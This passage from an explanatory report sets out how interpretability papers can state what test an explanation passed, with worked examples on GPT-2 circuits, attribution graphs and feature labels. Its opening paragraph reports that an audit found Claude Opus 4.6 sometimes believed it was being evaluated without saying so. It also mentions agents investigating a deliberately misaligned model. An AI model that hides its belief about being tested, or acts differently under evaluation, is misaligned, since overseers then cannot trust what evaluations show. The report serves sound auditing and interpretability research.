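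The usefulness argument applies to some uses more than others. A company can judge a monitor by how often it catches bad behaviour and how often it raises false alarms, without knowing why it works. But an investigator who says that a model misbehaved because it believed it was being tested is making a causal claim.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have evidence from both a benchmark and independent checks. They did not train their text descriptions to be faithful, but on the benchmark, AI agents that used the descriptions did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions also suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being evaluated without saying so. The researchers checked those descriptions with independent methods instead of relying on the benchmark.

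## How to state which test was run, with worked reports

Authors can state which test an explanation has passed before there is an agreed standard. The ten items below combine requests from several published proposals. None of the proposals contains exactly this list, and it is not an adopted standard.

### What to report

| Item | Why a reader needs it |
| --- | --- |
| The claim | "These parts are enough" and "the model depends on these parts" need different experiments |
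| The parts named | A head at one token position is a smaller part than the same head at every position |
| The criterion and its formula | The best "completeness" is 0 in some papers and 1 in others |
| What the experimenter changed, and to what value | Zeros, means and activity from other prompts remove different information |
| Which model ran, and what stayed fixed | A result in a replacement model may not hold in the original |
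| The metric and how the author averaged it | Dividing two averages and averaging many ratios give different scores |
| The prompts | A circuit may fail on wordings that nobody tried |
| The result and its spread | A good average can hide prompts on which the circuit fails |
| A comparison, such as random circuits of equal size | Almost any serious damage will disrupt a behaviour |
| The criteria that nobody tested | Readers may otherwise assume that passing one test means passing the others |

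The first item follows Lin and Liu, and most of the procedural items follow Miller and colleagues. Lan and colleagues suggest null baselines, such as a random model or scrambled labels, and want authors to report negative cases. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats each score as an average over stated distributions of inputs and interventions, so readers know which cases the score covers.

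Several of the items appear in a formula that Barez and colleagues use for the average effect of an intervention:

*s*(*S*, *B*) = E[*m*(*x*) − *m*(*x*; *S* ← *h̃*)]

Here E is the average over prompts *x* from the set *B*, *m* is the metric, *S* is the set of parts that the experimenter replaces, and *h̃* is the activity inserted in their place. For the indirect-object circuit, *S* is everything outside the circuit's 26 heads, and the effect is 0.46. A small effect here counts in the circuit's favour, but if *S* were the circuit itself, it would mean that the model barely depends on the circuit. A reader given only the number and the word "effect" can't tell which parts the experimenter replaced.

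Even a careful paper can leave the criterion unclear. Wang and colleagues write that their greedy search maximised the incompleteness score, which compares the circuit with the model. But the pseudocode in their appendix picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own score. Readers can't tell which version produced the largest gap.

### A report on the indirect-object circuit

| Item | Entry |
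| --- | --- |
| Claim | With the MLP layers running, these heads are enough to produce most of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name |
| Parts | 26 attention heads, each at its specified token position |
| Criteria | Faithfulness, \|*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)\|, and completeness under knockout, \|*F*(*C*∖*K*) − *F*(*M*∖*K*)\| |
| Change for faithfulness | Replace every other head, and the 26 heads at all other positions, with their means over three-name prompts from the same template |
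| Model | The original GPT-2 small, with no intervention on MLP layers, normalisation or embeddings |
| Metric | Logit difference, averaged over prompts before comparing circuit and model |
| Prompts | 15 sentence templates, with the opening names in either order, filled from lists of 100 first names and 20 places and objects |
| Faithfulness result | A gap of 0.46, so the circuit recovers 87% of the model's 3.56; no interval given |
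| Completeness result | Fails: small gaps for random sets and whole types of head, but up to 3.09 for sets from a greedy search |
| Comparison | A naive 13-head circuit, with a gap of 0.10; no random circuits |
| Not tested | Removing all 26 heads at once, ablating all connections outside the circuit, and agreement on the model's errors |

The entry for parts affects how small the circuit sounds. The 26 heads are 18% of the model's heads, but Wang and colleagues count each head at its own position, which makes the circuit 1.1% of all head-position pairs. Both figures are correct, but only the second matches the test, because the researchers also ablated the 26 heads at every other position.

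In a paper's abstract, the table might become:

> With all other heads mean-ablated and the MLP layers intact, 26 heads recover 87% of GPT-2 small's average logit difference on our prompts. The circuit is not complete, since a greedy search found sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the model very differently.

Later studies fill some of the gaps, but their results need separate entries. For example, Shi and colleagues compared the circuit with random ones but used a different ablation, so writing "87%, and better than random circuits" would combine the results of two different experiments.

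### A report on an attribution graph

A report on an attribution graph needs to name two models, because researchers build the graph from one model and test it in another. Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG".

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | On this prompt, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features for the words' initials, which promote "DAG" |
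| Parts | Groups of transcoder features, selected and labelled by hand |
| Model behind the graph | Local replacement model, with attention patterns and normalisation fixed and reconstruction errors added back |
| Model in the test | Original model, with attention patterns fixed |
| Change | Set every feature in a group to the negative of its usual value, over the range of layers that most reduces the output's logit |
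| Result | Suppressing the features for a word suppresses the features for its initial; suppressing "Digital" or "Analytics" also affects the features for "say DA_" |
| Not tested | Why the model attends to these words, and whether the groups in the diagram are sufficient |

The strength of the change belongs in the report because it can change the result. Ameisen and colleagues found that reversing the "say _A" group, which contains a single feature, had only a minor effect on the output, but they did see an effect when they set it to −5 times its usual value. If the report left out the strength, an author could defensibly say either that suppressing this group matters or that it hardly does.

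The best-known figures from *Circuit Tracing* do not belong in this table, because a reader may take them for measurements of the graph on the page. The 50% match on next tokens and the correlation of 0.72 summarise many prompts, and the completeness and replacement scores of 0.80 and 0.61 are for the "telephone" graph. An author can still cite all these figures as evidence about the method.

### A report on a feature label

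Researchers often label a feature after reading the passages on which it is most active. Suppose someone reads 20 such passages (the number is invented) and finds sums such as 36 + 59 = 95 in all of them. An honest report would be short:

> We labelled this feature "sum ends in 5" after reading the 20 passages where it was most active. We did not measure how often it is inactive on sums that end in 5. We did not intervene on the feature, so we do not know whether it affects the model's answers.

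Ameisen and colleagues made this mistake. They relied on the text that followed and took a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 to be a feature for sums that end in 5. The two labels agree on 36 + 59 but not on 27 + 48, whose sum also ends in 5. The researchers could correct the label because they had recorded the features' activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Of these sums, 1,000 end in 5. A feature that was active only when the first number ended in 6 and the second in 9 would respond to 100 of them, so the label "sum ends in 5" would have a recall of 10%.

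After such a check, the author could delete the sentence about missing cases, at least for addition, but would have to keep the one about interventions, because recording a feature's activity on 10,000 prompts does not alter the model.

### Weak sentences and precise ones

| Weak sentence | More precise sentence | Experiment it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The circuit is faithful." | "With all other heads mean-ablated, the circuit recovers 87% of the average logit difference." | Keep the circuit and ablate the rest |
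| "These heads are necessary." | "Mean-ablating all three name movers lowers the logit difference by 5%." | Ablate the heads in the intact model, and compare with as many random heads |
| "The circuit is complete." | "Among the sets of heads we tried, the largest gap between circuit and model was 3.09." | Ablate the same heads in both, and search for sets that produce a large gap |
| "The heads are connected as shown." | "Ablating every edge outside the diagram leaves *x*% of the logit difference." | Ablate edges, not whole heads |
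| "These heads track the repeated name." | "These heads carry the position where the repeated name first appeared, and little about which name it is." | Swap activity between prompts that differ in only one of these respects |
| "This direction has no effect." | "At this strength, we detected no change in the generated text that was specific to this direction." | Try control directions, and check that a larger change does alter the text |

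Writing a precise sentence can show that a vaguer one was wrong. When the name mover heads are removed, backup heads make up for most of the loss, so it would be wrong to call the name movers necessary. An author could instead claim that the name movers write the correct name to the output in ordinary runs, which requires measuring each head's direct contribution rather than the damage from removing it.

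A claim about what a head represents needs more than evidence that the head matters. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) argues against assigning a meaning to a part merely because ablating it hurts, restoring it helps and a classifier can read the information from it, and asks for matched interventions as well. Wang and colleagues ran one on the duplicate-token and induction heads. They replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from prompts where the repeated name had first appeared in the other position. The logit difference dropped at least 88% as much as it did when they altered the S-inhibition heads in the same way. When they changed the name but kept its position, the drop was less than 8% as large. They also listed checks they had skipped for lack of time, such as whether the duplicate-token heads' weights detect matching tokens, and that list is a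 good model for the "not tested" entry.

The last row of the table comes from *What Would Falsify It?*, which altered a model's activity along a chosen direction and looked for changes in the text it generated. In one set of prompts, every text that changed under one control direction also changed under the other, by the same amount. The paper reports that it detected no effect specific to the chosen direction, but that this does not show the directions are equivalent. Text changes only when a different token becomes the most likely one, so a real effect on the logits can leave the text unchanged. The paper also confirmed that a deliberately large change altered the text, which shows that the intervention was working.

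### How one change alters the permitted sentence

An experiment on the four S-inhibition heads shows how much can depend on a single item. Wang and colleagues ran the model on ordinary prompts but replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs from other prompts. The parts, the model and the metric stayed the same, and only the source of the replacement activity varied. In the examples below, the model is completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to":

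| Source of the replacement activity | What differs from the original | Average logit difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No replacement | Nothing | 3.55 |
| "When Anna and Tom … Tom gave" | The names are unrelated | 2.45 |
| "When John and Mary … Mary gave" | The other name repeats, in the same position | 1.77 |
| "When John and Mary … John gave" | The same name repeats, but first appears in the other position | −0.99 |
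| "When Mary and John … Mary gave" | Both the name and its position | −3.16 |

A researcher who ran only the experiment with unrelated names could report that the heads carry some information about which name repeats. The researcher could not report anything about position, because position was the same in both prompts. If they ran only the last experiment, they could report that the heads' output determines which name the model prefers, but not which kind of information is responsible.

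An author needs at least two of these experiments to claim that position matters more than the name, and they have to be comparable. Using unrelated names only removes the information about which name repeats, whereas swapping the position supplies wrong information. The fair comparison is therefore between 1.77 and −0.99, because both experiments give the later heads wrong information about one thing.

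How often the experimenter makes a change also matters. In an interchange test, the experimenter may swap each of the explanation's variables with some probability *p*. Asiaee points out that a score at *p* = 0.1 supports a claim about mild interventions, while a score at *p* = 0.5 supports a claim about much more severe ones. With ten variables, the test would swap one on average in the first case and five in the second. Readers can't tell which was done from the statement "The explanation matches the model under interventions."

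### What reporting costs

An author can report most of the items without any further computation, because running the experiment already required knowing the claim, the parts, the formula, the replacement value, the model, the metric and the prompts. Listing untested criteria takes no computing time either, though it may make the paper look weaker.

Reporting the spread takes almost no extra work, because an experiment that produces an average has already produced a score for each prompt. The author can use those scores to report the quartiles and the worst cases. If the author also saves the logits, one run is enough to compute the logit difference, the KL divergence and answer agreement, and to average the ratios in both ways.

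A narrow confidence interval may require more prompts. For scores between 0 and 1, Asiaee gives a simple formula for the number of tests that guarantees a margin of error of ε with probability 1 − δ:

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. A margin of 0.05 then takes 738 tests, and a margin of 0.01 takes 18,445. The formula is conservative because it doesn't account for how much the scores vary. It also holds only if the researcher fixed *n* in advance. Someone who watches the results and stops when they look good needs a wider margin, about 0.11 after 738 tests under Asiaee's simplest method. A method that adapts to the variation in the scores needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments.

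An author should state the limits of these guarantees. Faithfulness ratios can exceed 1, so Asiaee clips patching scores to between 0 and 1 before averaging, which hides overshoot. The interval also applies only to the stated distribution of prompts. Testing 18,445 sentences from 15 templates would precisely estimate the average for those templates but provide no information about a sixteenth template.

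Removal tests and random controls need new experiments, but these take little compute compared with finding the circuit. In Khadka's experiments on GPT-2 small, scoring a candidate circuit took one forward pass, while the automated method ACDC needed 11,918 passes to find an indirect-object circuit. A removal test and 100 random circuits would add less than 1% to that. Khadka reports both kinds of check for a gendered-pronoun circuit, using the scale 1 − KL/KL₀, where KL₀ is the divergence after cutting every edge. The circuit scored 0.997, while the model without the circuit and a random circuit of the same size both scored 0.00.

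The random circuit is easy to beat, however, because 628 edges are only about 2% of the graph and a random 2% will rarely connect into anything useful. Khadka also made a harder comparison, against the same number of edges taken from the top of an attribution ranking. The new method's circuits were at least as faithful on nine of ten behaviours.

Authors can also easily forget to report the number of attempts, though doing so takes no extra work. Khadka's method runs sixteen times and keeps the most faithful circuit, and Ameisen and colleagues choose the range of layers with the largest effect. Both papers report this selection. Picking the best of several results tends to inflate the score unless the researcher measures the chosen result again on new prompts.

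Searching for failures of completeness takes more computation. A greedy search that tries ten heads at each of ten steps, scoring both the circuit and the model each time, needs about 200 evaluations. Ten repeats bring the total to 2,000, still well below ACDC's 11,918. Such a search can't prove that a circuit is complete, so the author should report how many sets of heads it tried.

For feature-based explanations, most of the work comes before any test. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. Once the transcoder exists, each intervention takes only about one run of the model. The remaining work is mostly done by people, who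 have to group the features, label them and write down what each intervention should do before running it.
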